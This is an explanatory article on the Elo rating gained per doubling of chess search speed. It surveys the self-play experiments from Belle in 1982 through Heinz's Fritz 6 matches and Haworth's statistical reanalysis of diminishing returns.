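# Elo gained per doubling of chess search speed: an early curve relating computing power to performance

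## Elo ratings, search depth and machine speed

A chess program plays better on a faster computer. Its Elo gain per doubling is the number of rating points it gains when its search runs twice as fast and nothing else changes. Researchers began to estimate this figure in the late 1970s. If every doubling of speed added the same number of points, they could combine the figure with a guess about how fast hardware would improve to predict the year a machine would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Such forecasts relied on a plot of playing strength against the logarithm of computing power, similar to the scaling curves that AI researchers now draw for trained models.

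A faster machine wins more games because it searches deeper. The Elo gain per extra move of depth is different from the gain per doubling of speed, and converting between them requires knowing how many doublings it takes to search one move deeper.

### What a rating difference means

The scale comes from Arpad Elo, a physicist who rebuilt the ratings of the United States Chess Federation around 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted his system in 1970. A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes a system in which rating differences convert into expected scores, and scores convert back into rating differences. In the form now usual, a player who stands D points above an opponent can expect to take this share of the points:

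expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating difference D | Expected score of the stronger player | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.78 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |

The last row, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, is the easiest to remember, and Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* starts from it. Elo used the normal curve, and his table has 0.57, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92 for the same four gaps, so the choice of curve hardly matters until the gap is wide.

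Run backwards, the formula turns a match result into a rating difference. If s is the scoring rate (points won divided by games played), then

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A program that scores 16 points in a 20-game match is estimated to be 241 Elo points stronger than its opponent. Turning one loss into a win raises its score to 17 and the estimate to 301, a change of 60 Elo points. Near an even score the same change matters less, and going from 10 points to 11 adds only 35 Elo points. A perfect score gives no finite estimate, so the FIDE rating regulations (2023) use a notional difference of 800. Lopsided matches therefore measure differences in strength poorly, which is a problem for studying search depth because a program that searches one move deeper than its twin tends to win by a lopsided score.

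A rating also has meaning only within the pool of players in which it arose. Adding 500 points to everybody would change no prediction, and Elo kept 2000 as the level of a strong club player because chess players were used to it. On the human scale, a player is commonly called a "master" at 2200, FIDE requires 2400 for the title of international master and 2500 for grandmaster, and Kasparov peaked at 2851. Machines are hard to place on this scale. Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that games between computers do not connect to the human ratings, and that forty years of notable matches between computers and people under tournament conditions add up to a few hundred games at most. A program that rates 200 points above a slower copy of itself may therefore gain a quite different amount against grandmasters.

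The formula doesn't fit every pool equally well either. Berg compared it with about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 games between engines (chess programs) rated above 2900. Among the humans, the weaker player did somewhat better than the formula predicts when the rating gap was wide. Among the engines, the stronger side scored more than the formula predicts. Converting one lopsided engine result into Elo points may therefore overstate the difference in strength, and the differences measured in a series of matches between closely rated engines may not add up to the difference measured in a single match between the strongest and the weakest. Berg also estimated the advantage of moving first at about 35 points for humans and 39 for engines, enough to hide a small effect if the two sides don't play White equally often.

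Draws also limit rating gains. In Berg's data, equally rated engines drew between 46 and 84 per cent of their games, and stronger engines drew more often. Regan considers a strong engine that can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent. If that share is one in five, the engine always scores at least 10 per cent, so even a perfect opponent cannot be rated more than about 382 points above it. Rating gains near the top of the scale can therefore shrink simply because few points are left to win.

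### How a program turns speed into depth

Classical chess programs, such as Deep Blue, choose a move by looking ahead. The program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. One move by one side is a *ply*, a word that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel, an early machine learning researcher. A full move in chess, one by White and one by Black, is two plies. Each position the program examines is a *node*, and its speed is usually measured in nodes per second.

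The program has to stop searching at some depth. It scores each position there mostly by counting material: 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. It also adjusts for factors such as king safety. A count taken halfway through an exchange of queens would be badly wrong, so the program first plays out the captures, a step known as quiescence search.

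The program then backs the numbers up using the minimax procedure. A position takes the value of the continuation that is best for the program if the program is to move, or worst for it if the opponent is to move. Each available move ends up with the value it has if both sides play their best from there on, as estimated by the evaluation, and the program plays the move with the highest value.

Searching deeper is difficult because the tree grows so quickly. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each further ply multiplies the work by about 35. Two plies lead to about 1,225 positions, four plies to 1.5 million and six plies to 1.8 billion.

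Much of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has established that its first candidate move keeps the material level. The first reply it examines to the second candidate wins a knight for the opponent. The second candidate is therefore worse than the first, whatever the remaining replies lead to, and the program can drop it without examining them. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree without changing the value that minimax would find. In the best case, it visits about the square root of the number of nodes that plain minimax visits (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997, *From MiniMax to Manhattan*).

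That best case requires the program to try the strongest move first at every node, which is why programmers have spent so much effort on ordering moves. Marsland gives the exact count of end positions for a tree with W moves at every node and a depth of D plies, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in one term and down in the other. With 35 moves and six plies, the search examines 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Going from four plies to five multiplies the count by 18, while going from five to six does not quite double it. On average, each of these two plies multiplies the count by √35, or about 5.9.

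The relation between speed and strength depends on the average. A program's *effective branching factor* is the factor by which its search time grows when the depth rises by one ply. Regan puts it at about 6 for a program that relies on alpha-beta cutoffs alone. Other techniques lower it. A transposition table stores positions already searched, so the program need not search them again when it reaches them by a different order of moves. Null-move pruning lets one side pass, and if that side still stands well enough, the program stops searching there on the assumption that some real move would do at least as well. Late move reductions search only the most promising few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, which Regan says is enough to bring the branching factor below 2. Unlike plain alpha-beta, null-move pruning and late move reductions risk missing a good move.

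Programs search in rounds, first to one ply, then two, then three, until the time for the move runs out. Because the rounds grow geometrically, the early ones take little time compared with the last. A machine must be faster by the full branching factor to complete one more round in the same time. With a branching factor of 5.5, doubling the speed adds an average of 0.41 ply, which in practice means an extra round on some moves and none on others.

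### From points per ply to points per doubling

Write b for the effective branching factor. One more ply takes b times as much computation. A series of n doublings multiplies computation by 2ⁿ, so one ply costs log₂(b) doublings. Whatever the ply adds to the rating, those doublings share it between them:

gain per doubling = gain per ply / log₂(b)

Monty Newborn, who organised the first computer chess tournaments and drew his evidence from programs that played in them, suggested what became the standard rule: doubling the speed of a brute-force program, one that examines every legal move, adds about 100 rating points. Joe Condon and Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, combined this rule with a branching factor of 5.5. An extra ply then takes log₂(5.5) = 2.46 doublings of speed and adds 246 points, which writers usually round to 250. The 5.5 is reasonable for a brute-force program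 of the period and slightly below the 5.9 of perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

Now hold the value of a ply at 246 points and change only the pruning.

| Effective branching factor | Doublings needed for one ply | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (no pruning) | 5.13 | 48 |
| 5.5 | 2.46 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 155 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 246 |

A result of "250 points per ply" is therefore compatible with almost any gain per doubling until somebody supplies the branching factor.

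The table's figures are only calculated, though, and a program with a branching factor of 2 should not be expected to gain 246 points per doubling. A ply of heavily pruned search probably adds less strength than a ply of full search, because the program has examined many of the alternatives less deeply or not at all. Programs also count plies differently. Regan notes that the engine Rybka treated its bottom four levels of search as a single unit, so its reported depth of 10 was arguably comparable to 13 or 14 in other engines. Most programs also extend forcing lines, such as replies to check, beyond the nominal depth. An experiment that fixes the depth at eight plies therefore limits only the nominal depth, and the program still applies its usual extensions and pruning.

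Gains per doubling are safer than gains per ply for comparing programs, because doubling the computing time means the same thing in any program. Doubling the number of processors, however, does not double a chess program's speed. Marsland also found that the transposition table has to grow with the depth of the search, or the program overwrites entries before it can use them. An experiment that doubles the time but not the memory may therefore understate the gain from a machine twice as large.

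If the gain per doubling is constant, rating rises linearly with the logarithm of speed, which makes large extrapolations easy. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle's speed rose from 200 nodes per second as a pure software program to about 160,000 in its final hardware form. That is a factor of 800, or 9.6 doublings, and at a branching factor of 5.5 it adds 3.9 plies. The speedup should add about 960 points by Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling, but only 675 at 70 points per doubling. A difference of 30 points per doubling therefore changes the predicted gain by well over a full class on Elo's scale, where each class spans 200 points.

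The line may also flatten if returns diminish, which can mean either that each further ply adds fewer points than the last or that each further doubling does. These are equivalent only while the branching factor stays fixed. If the factor rises with depth, a program can gain the same number of points from every ply but fewer from each successive doubling.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct way to measure the slope is to play a program against a copy of itself that differs only in search depth, time or speed, as Thompson did with Belle. Such a match isolates the effect of search better than any other method, but because the two opponents are nearly identical, the result may not carry over to games against people or other programs.

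Counting how often one more ply changes the program's preferred move takes less computing time than playing games. If the move never changed, deeper search would be useless. But a changed move is not always better, and converting the count into Elo points requires further assumptions.

Tournament ratings are useful to forecasters because they put programs on the same scale as human players. But the programs that earned higher ratings had better software as well as faster machines, so a plot of rating against speed overstates the gain from speed. Much later systems learned to play through training. They use computation both to train and to choose each move, and each use has its own Elo gain per doubling.

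## Self-play experiments, 1982 to 1997

When one chess program beats another, the cause may be a faster machine, a better opening book, a sounder evaluation or a bug in the loser. In a self-play match, a program plays a copy of itself that searches more. Both copies use the same opening book and evaluation and have the same bugs, so any lasting difference in their results comes from the extra search.

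Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, lists seven self-play experiments from 1982 to 1997. He writes that almost everybody expected the benefit of extra search to shrink as programs searched deeper. In self-play, scoring rates would then fall with depth. For example, a five-ply copy might take 80 per cent of the points from a four-ply copy, while a nine-ply copy took only 60 per cent from an eight-ply copy. None of the seven experiments showed such a clear decline.

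Five of the experiments limited the depth of search, and the other two limited its time or speed. A depth limit is easy to reproduce, because a five-ply search examines the same positions on a slow machine as on a fast one. But it is less like a real game, because when few pieces remain, a program playing against the clock has time to search deeper, while a program with a fixed depth still stops at that depth. A limit on time or speed avoids this problem and gives the gain per doubling directly, but the result depends on the machine.

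The two copies of the program have to match in everything except search depth. Heinz mentions the engine settings, the opening book, any endgame databases and the size of the transposition table. Giving the deeper copy a larger table so that it finishes sooner changes table size as well as depth. Heinz also points out that "fixed depth" usually means a fixed iteration depth, which limits only the nominal depth, so an eight-ply search can involve far more searching in one program than in another.

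### Belle against Belle

Thompson published the first experiment in 1982, using Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Copies one ply apart played matches of 20 games, starting with four plies against three and ending with eight against seven, for 100 games in all. Newborn's later book on Deep Blue gives the scores of the first two matches. The three-ply copy took 4 points out of 20 from the four-ply copy, which in turn took 5.5 out of 20 from the five-ply copy. The deeper side therefore scored 16 and 14.5 points, and the formula for turning a scoring rate into a rating difference gives

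16 of 20: s = 0.80, D = 400 × log₁₀(0.80 / 0.20) = +241

14.5 of 20: s = 0.725, D = 400 × log₁₀(0.725 / 0.275) = +168

The average gain over the five matches was 246 points per ply, the same figure that Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling gives at a branching factor of 5.5. The five gains total 1,230 points, and the first two matches account for only 409 of them. The three deeper matches therefore averaged about 270 points, so in this experiment the later plies gained more than the earlier ones.

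Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in 1983. Six versions of Belle, searching from four to nine plies, played a round robin of 300 games, 20 between each pair. Each additional ply added an average of 217 points.

The two designs measure slightly different things. In the first experiment, each gain depends on a single match between neighbouring versions. In a round robin, the nine-ply version's rating also depends on its games against the four-ply version, nearly all of which it should win. Such a one-sided match provides little information about the size of the gap in strength.

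### Did Belle's curve flatten?

Condon and Thompson compared their ratings with the gain of 250 points per ply they expected from Newborn's rule. The prediction held from four to six plies, the range Newborn had observed in existing programs. At greater depths, they wrote, ratings "do not grow as fast as predicted", and they left any major conclusions to the reader. Newborn later placed this slowdown at ratings above 2000. A curve of his own was almost linear up to a rating of about 2500.

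In a 2005 oral history interview, Thompson called the curve "asymptotic", meaning that it levels off towards a limit. He said Belle had been on the steep part, where one couldn't tell where the curve would level off. He recalled that each doubling of computing power was still worth 100 points at the time.

One online commenter doubts that there was any flattening. He thinks the experimenters limited their computing time and mistook a steady logarithmic gain for one that was levelling off. Such a mistake is easy to make, because a plot of rating against speed flattens sharply even when every doubling adds the same number of points. If a program starts at one unit of speed and gains 100 points per doubling, the first doubling takes one extra unit of speed and the tenth takes 512.

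However, this explanation doesn't fit Condon and Thompson's measurements. They rated Belle by search depth, which already rises with the logarithm of computation. With a constant branching factor, a steady Elo gain per doubling would make a graph of rating against depth a straight line. The graph could flatten without a decline in the gain per doubling only if Belle's later plies took fewer doublings than its earlier ones.

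The small number of games is a better reason for doubt. The 73-point Elo difference between the two matches worked out above comes from 1.5 game points in 20 games. The results of the two experiments also conflict, since both covered four to eight plies with the same machine and the first showed no flattening there. Belle's results are consistent with either a gentle bend or a straight line.

Nobody continued to greater depths because the matches would have required too much computation. At a branching factor of 5.5, searching five plies deeper takes about 5,000 times as much computation, so a match between the eight-ply and nine-ply versions takes thousands of times as long as one between the three-ply and four-ply versions. Newborn thought that this was why Thompson had stopped.

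### Doubling the time or the speed

Szabo and Szabo (1988) connected two Atari ST home computers and had copies of their program TechMate play each other at different time settings. The machines played 6,882 games, more than all the other experiments put together. The Szabos combined the results with those from Belle to fit a technology curve, which plots playing strength against the logarithm of computing power. They concluded that the advantage of better technology "rapidly decreases" as machines and algorithms become more powerful.

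Heinz describes the same data more cautiously. He gives an average gain of 156 points per doubling of search time and sees only slight diminishing returns at the longer settings. Matches ranged from 32 to 1,367 games. Any claim that the gains flatten depends on the long searches, and Heinz considers these to have too few games for reliable conclusions.

Combining TechMate's data with Belle's may have made the curve's bend look sharper. TechMate gained 156 points per doubling, while Belle gained about 90 to 100 if each extra ply took 2.46 doublings. A curve through TechMate's results at the slow end and Belle's at the fast end would flatten even if each program's line were straight. Showing diminishing returns therefore requires results from a single program across the whole range of speeds.

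Peter Mysliwietz ran a self-play experiment for his 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Paderborn. His program Zugzwang divided its search among many processors. He varied the number of processors to produce a series of versions, each roughly twice as fast as the one before. Each version played 50 games against the next, for a total of 450 games over nine doublings.

In Mysliwietz's experiment, the average gain was 109 Elo points per doubling of search speed, with no sign of a decline. Over nine doublings, a 512-fold increase in speed, this put the fastest version about 980 points above the slowest. Because Mysliwietz defined the steps by search speed and not by the number of processors, the figure isn't reduced by the losses that occur when processors share a search. However, Heinz put the true value anywhere between 76 and 143, and Mysliwietz himself criticised the self-play experiments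 of the time for their statistical uncertainty.

The Zugzwang experiment also covered a narrower range of search depths than the Belle experiments. Its nine doublings amount to about 3.7 plies at a branching factor of 5.5, whereas each Belle experiment spanned five plies. A program's gains can hold steady over 3.7 plies and still shrink at greater depths.

### Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk

Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon University varied chess knowledge as well as search depth. Their chess machine Hitech played against Lotech, a version of itself with a simpler evaluation. Each program had six versions, which searched from four to nine plies deep, and all twelve versions played a round robin of 16-game matches. The team published the results of the 1,056 games in 1990.

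The full table of Hitech scores survives in a 1999 newsgroup thread. In *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed matches between copies of a program whose search depths differed by one ply, apparently unaware that others had already played them. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, replied by typing out the table. He mistyped a few entries, but they can be corrected from the row totals, because every match appears twice, once for each side.

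According to Hyatt, Lotech's evaluation covered material, the placement of pieces near the centre and pawn structure, but not king safety or other specific knowledge. At nine plies, Lotech scored 9.5 out of 16 against Hitech at six plies and 8.5 against Hitech at seven. The missing knowledge was therefore worth about two plies of search or a little less.

Heinz reports average gains of 195 points per ply for Hitech and 232 for Lotech. Lotech may have gained more because search could make up for the chess knowledge it lacked. A program that evaluates king safety can recognise a dangerous attack in advance, while one that doesn't has to search until the attack wins something. Gains per ply appeared smaller from six plies onwards, but Heinz found no clear trend at the greater depths.

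Phoenix, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, gained 228 points per ply in 120 games in 1996. The match between its nine-ply and eight-ply versions might suggest a smaller gain at the greatest depth tested, but 20 games are too few to establish that.

The Turk, written by Yngvi Björnsson and Andreas Junghanns, played 80 games per match and gained about 200 points per ply. From six plies onwards, the deeper copy's scoring rate rose, which if anything suggests increasing returns per ply.

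*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) summarised the chess experiments as showing that a program searching one ply deeper scores roughly 80 per cent. Heinz places the scoring rates in their data between 70 and 80 per cent. Since 70 per cent corresponds to 147 Elo points and 80 per cent to 241, the gain per ply could fall by more than a third while the scoring rate stayed within that range.

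The Alberta researchers disputed that returns in chess were constant. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, called the earlier linear results "misleading" and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs. Junghanns and colleagues argued that the programs' frequent errors at depths up to nine plies hid the decline in returns.

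### The slopes side by side

The table gives the average gains that Heinz reports. An asterisk marks a figure converted by assuming a branching factor of 5.5, at which one ply requires 2.46 doublings.

| Program and year of publication | What differed between copies | Total games | Games per match | Elo gain per ply | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | Depth, 3 to 8 plies | 100 | 20 | 246 | 100* |
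| Belle, 1983 | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 300 | 20 | 217 | 88* |
| TechMate, 1988 | Search time | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 384* | 156 |
| Hitech, 1990 | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 1,056, including Lotech | 16 | 195 | 79* |
| Lotech, 1990 | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 1,056, including Hitech | 16 | 232 | 94* |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Search speed, nine doublings | 450 | 50 | 268* | 109 |
| Phoenix, 1996 | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 120 | 20 | 228 | 93* |
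| The Turk, 1997 | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 480 | 80 | about 200 | 81* |

Published accounts disagree about some of the dates and depths. Newborn dates both Belle experiments to the late 1970s, while Thompson remembered the early 1980s, so the table uses the years of publication. For the second Belle experiment, Heinz gives a range of three to nine plies in the newsgroup thread and four to nine in his later paper. The total of 300 games supports the later range, because six versions form 15 pairs and each pair played 20 games. Seven versions would have needed 420 games. Heinz also gives both ranges for Phoenix. Its 120 games make six matches between neighbouring versions, which fits three to nine plies but not four to nine.

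The measured gains per ply are fairly close together, between 195 and 246 points. TechMate's converted gain is far outside this range only because the conversion assumes Belle's branching factor, which a program on an Atari did not necessarily have. If TechMate's branching factor was 3, each ply required 1.58 doublings, and its 156 points per doubling come to 247 per ply, almost the same as Belle's first result. Likewise, a branching factor of 4 would raise The Turk's gain per doubling from 81 points to 100. Only the TechMate and Zugzwang experiments measured the gain per doubling directly.

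People outside the original teams could not easily check these figures because all the programs were proprietary, and Belle, Hitech, Lotech and Zugzwang also depended on special hardware. Heinz's main complaint was that the matches were too short to measure the rating differences with confidence.

### Gains against other opponents

Even with enough games, a self-play match may exaggerate the Elo gained from an extra ply of search. The six-ply copy of a program finds nearly every tactic that the five-ply copy finds, and some that it misses. The five-ply copy has no offsetting strength, such as better evaluation of pawn structure or an opening that the other copy plays badly, so the deeper copy's small advantage helps it in game after game. A different opponent would have strengths of its own, and many games would be decided by weaknesses that an extra ply doesn't fix.

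Berliner's team raised questions early about the size of rating differences in self-play. Heinz cites their Hitech paper for these "unresolved questions" but still considers self-play the best method available. The team's own games allow a rough test, because versions of Lotech played against Hitech as well as against each other.

Against the five-ply Hitech, Lotech scored 4 out of 16 when searching five plies and 14 out of 16 when searching nine. Those scores correspond to 191 Elo points below Hitech and 338 above it, a rise of 529 points over four plies, or 132 per ply. In direct matches between versions of Lotech one ply apart, the deeper side scored 13, 14, 14 and 14 out of 16, which converts to a total of 1,269 points over the same four plies, or 317 per ply.

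| Versions compared | Gain per ply in matches between neighbours | Gain per ply against the related program |
|---|---|---|
| Lotech, 5 to 9 plies | 317 | 149 against Hitech at 4 plies, 132 against Hitech at 5 |
| Hitech, 4 to 9 plies | 237 | 188 against Lotech at 8 plies, 178 against Lotech at 9 |

The last column uses all the opponents against which every version in the row scored more than 0 and less than 16, so the comparison leaves out no usable opponent. Each match had only 16 games, so the individual figures are rough. But the gain is smaller against the related program in all four comparisons, and for Lotech it is less than half as large.

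The rating formula may account for some of the difference. Berg found that with modern engines the stronger side tends to score more than the formula predicts, so adding up a chain of lopsided matches can inflate the total. Whatever the cause, a program that gains 250 points per ply in self-play may not gain as much against other opponents. If Belle's gains shrank in the same proportions as those of Hitech and Lotech, its 246 points would become between 100 and 195. That estimate still relies on matches between related programs, since Lotech was a simplified Hitech, and none of the matches involved human players.

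Modern engines show a similar gap. The online article *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish. They differed by 631 Elo points when they played each other, but by only 379 on the CCRL list, which rates engines from games against many opponents. The two versions also differed in software, so the comparison confirms that matches between related engines can exaggerate a difference in strength, but it doesn't show how much they exaggerate the effect of search speed alone.

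Self-play can also understate a gain. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson describes a change that added knowledge about attacks on the king to the chess engine Ares. The new version gained 28 points against the old one, but he suspected that the real gain might be twice as large, because the old version never launched such attacks and so never tested the new version's better defence. This problem matters most when a programmer adds knowledge. When only the search depth changes, both copies use the same evaluation, and the Hitech and Lotech scores suggest that self-play then exaggerates the gain.

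This exaggeration is a serious problem for forecasting results against grandmasters, because the predicted date depends on the steepness of the line. It matters less for deciding whether the line bends. If self-play doubled every gain, a straight line would stay straight and a falling gain per ply would still fall. The bend would mislead only if the exaggeration changed with depth, for instance if deeper-searching copies of a program drew more of their games against each other than against other opponents.

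## The test for diminishing returns with thousands of games

In Belle's first match, the four-ply copy scored 16 points out of 20 against the three-ply copy, which converts to a gain of 241 Elo points. Another 20 games between the same two copies would probably have ended in a different score, because chance affects every game. The *standard error* measures how far a scoring rate typically strays from its true value through chance alone. For a scoring rate s over n games,

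standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 0.80 over 20 games has a standard error of 0.089. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 0.62 to 0.98, so the fourth ply may have added between 89 and 640 Elo points.

Even that range is approximate, because the formula relies on the normal curve. Heinz warns that it is accurate only if each side scores more than four points. Otherwise, it understates the possible error. Belle's three-ply copy scored exactly four, so it does not meet this condition.

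The range narrows with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. The table shows this for a deeper copy that scores 70 per cent, which converts to 147 Elo points.

| Games in the match | Standard error, percentage points | 95 per cent range of the Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | −1 to 383 |
| 80 | 5.1 | 70 to 241 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 111 to 186 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 124 to 171 |
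| 3,000 | 0.8 | 134 to 161 |

A test for diminishing returns has to compare two estimates of the gain from an extra ply, each with its own error. In matches of 80 games, the length The Turk played, the gain could halve from one ply to the next and the difference would still be within the range expected from chance.

### How many games are enough

Heinz (2000), in *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, applied this kind of calculation, which required only the scoring rates and the number of games, to the published self-play experiments in chess, checkers and Othello. No experiment showed diminishing returns with statistical confidence, and the chess matches were too short to rule them out. The conclusions one could draw with confidence were the same for all three games. There was therefore no statistical support for some researchers' claim that chess was an anomaly because its returns seemed to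 hold steady while those in checkers and Othello shrank.

He then used hypothetical match results to estimate how many games the test would need. He conjectured that 400 games per program version would be enough to demonstrate diminishing returns, but that measuring them would take at least 1,000. In his report on the experiment that followed, he asked for at least 1,000 games per match.

These numbers are rules of thumb, because a steep decline takes fewer games to detect than a gentle one. With 1,000 games in each of two matches, a fall in the scoring rate from 66 to 63 per cent is 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to be sure the decline is real. A researcher with matches of that length could detect a decline over several plies but not from each ply to the next.

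### Fritz 6 against itself

For his own experiment, Heinz chose Fritz 6, a commercial program by Frans Morsch and Matthias Feist. Anyone could buy a copy and repeat the matches on an ordinary PC. The publisher, ChessBase, had added the option of handicap matches at Heinz's request. The games began in December 1999 and ran for months on several PCs with 300 to 500 MHz processors.

In each match, one copy of Fritz played another that searched one ply less. The iteration depths were fixed, ranging from six plies against five to twelve against eleven. Every copy had a 32-megabyte transposition table. Heinz switched off learning from earlier games, endgame databases, early resignation and thinking during the opponent's time. He also set the program's "contempt" to zero so that neither copy would be biased against draws.

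Two copies of Fritz that always began from the same position would tend to repeat the same game. The program therefore picked its openings at random from a large book, with the variety of play set to the maximum. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

Heinz checked the book with a calibration match of 3,000 games between two identical eight-ply copies, one of which always played White. White won 924, drew 1,288 and lost 788, scoring 52.3 per cent, a small but real advantage of about 16 Elo points. The copies alternated colours in the other matches, so the advantage helped both equally.

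Heinz published a first report after 17,150 games and later extended every match to 3,000 games, for a total of 24,000 including the calibration match. Haworth's 2003 statistical note, *Self-Play*, lists the final results. The percentages are for the deeper-searching copy.

| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Scoring rate | Elo gain from the extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | +159 |
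| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | +169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | +137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | +134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | +115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | +92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | +84 |

The seventh ply added 169 Elo points and the twelfth added half as many. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Heinz assumed that every ply was worth the same. The deeper copy would then have the same true scoring rate in all seven matches, and that rate should fall inside the 95 per cent range of each. The range is 70.9 to 74.1 per cent (155 to 183 points) for seven plies against six, and 60.1 to 63.6 per cent (71 to 97 points) for twelve against eleven. No rate lies in both ranges, so the results contradict constant returns per ply.

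### Haworth's recalculation

Haworth showed that Heinz's results supported a stronger claim than Heinz made. Heinz's formula counts two draws as a win plus a loss, which overstates how much the results varied. A draw is worth half a point, which is close to the deeper copy's average per game, so scores vary less when a match has many draws than when the same total comes from wins and losses.

To allow for this, Haworth treated the draw as a third outcome. The variance of a single game is the average of the squared score minus the square of the average score. A win contributes 1 to the average of the squares and a draw contributes a quarter. If d is the share of draws, the share of wins is s − d/2, and the variance comes to

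(s − d/2) + d/4 − s² = s(1 − s) − d/4

Heinz calculates the variance of a single game's score as s(1 − s), where s is the average score, without correcting for draws. For twelve plies against eleven, this gives 0.236. Subtracting a quarter of the draw rate lowers the variance to 0.103, which reduces the standard error from 0.89 to 0.59 percentage points.

Haworth also compared matches differently from Heinz, who looked for ranges that did not overlap. For that, the gap between two scores must exceed the sum of their margins of error. Because the matches are independent, chance is unlikely to push one score that far up and the other that far down at once. Haworth used the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors and is smaller than their plain sum.

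For example, the scoring rate fell by 3.0 percentage points from the tenth ply to the eleventh. Heinz's two error margins add up to 3.4 points, so the ranges overlap and his method cannot confirm a decline. When the errors are combined properly, the drop is 2.5 standard errors, and Haworth's confidence in it is 99.3 per cent. When draws are also counted as draws, the drop is 3.6 standard errors.

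| Plies compared | Change in Elo gain | Confidence in a decline, draws split into wins and losses | Confidence in a decline, draws as a third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th and 7th | +10 | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 7th and 8th | −32 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 8th and 9th | −3 | 63.6% | 68.4% |
| 9th and 10th | −19 | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 10th and 11th | −23 | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 11th and 12th | −8 | 79.9% | 89.5% |

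Haworth's percentages are better read as the probability that the true scoring rate fell, for someone who had no opinion before seeing the results. He describes them as the probability that another match of the same length would show the decline again, but that probability is lower because a new match would have chance errors of its own. Where the table has 89.5 per cent, the probability of a repeat is about 81 per cent.

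Both men treated the 3,000 games of a match as independent trials. If the copies sometimes repeated a game move for move, a match contains less information than its length suggests. Heinz (2003) addressed how to detect duplicate games in a follow-up article. Playing each opening with both colours has the opposite effect, because an opening that favours White helps each copy once, which makes the score less variable. Neither effect changes the main result. In Haworth's more cautious calculation, the scores for the seventh and twelfth plies are 8.9 standard errors apart, and the gap would still exceed six standard errors if half of the games were duplicates.

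### Odd plies, even plies and shallow searches

One question Haworth left open is whether it would be safer to compare matches two plies apart than matches at neighbouring plies. A search may end after the program's own move or after the opponent's, and the evaluation may favour the side that has just moved or the side about to move. Adding a seventh ply may therefore have a different effect from adding an eighth, regardless of any diminishing returns. In Fritz's results, the gain fell at every two-ply step, from the sixth ply to the eighth, tenth and twelfth, and from the seventh to the ninth and eleventh. Haworth's confidence in each decline exceeds 99.9 per cent when draws count as a third outcome.

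He also asked why the seventh ply added more than the sixth. The ten-point difference could be chance, though the odds based on the data are about eight to one that the rise is real. Perhaps an extra ply adds little when a program searches very shallowly, more when it searches somewhat deeper, and less again beyond that.

Althoefer (2010), in *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*, found this pattern in simpler games. His program played a number of random games to the end after each legal move and chose the move with the best average result. He matched it against a copy that played twice as many random games. In the board game ConHex, the copy with more scored 63 per cent (a gain of 92 Elo) when it played two random games per move against one, 79 per cent (230 Elo) at 32 against 16, and 55 per cent (35 Elo) at 1,024 against 512. Althoefer's explanation is that both copies play poorly at the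 low end and about as well as the method allows at the high end.

He cites Fritz's match of six plies against five as a possible sign of the same pattern in chess, but leaves open whether programs that use alpha-beta search show it at all. His calculations also help explain the steady gains in the early chess experiments. If the weaker side's true share over five successive doublings were 41, 40, 39, 40 and 41 per cent, chance would hide the curve in matches of a few hundred games, and the experimenter would report a roughly constant rate. Steady returns over a few plies might therefore belong to the flat part of a curve that falls later.

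Finally, Haworth asked what happens to the scoring rate as the search depth grows without limit. If both copies eventually play perfectly, an extra ply gives no advantage and the rate must settle at 50 per cent. Twelve plies are too few to show how fast it approaches that figure.

### How much of the decline comes from draws

As search depth increased, the share of games won by the deeper copy of Fritz fell from 56 to 35 per cent, and the share drawn rose by almost the same amount. Its losses stayed near 11 per cent at every depth, and Haworth could not explain why they showed no trend.

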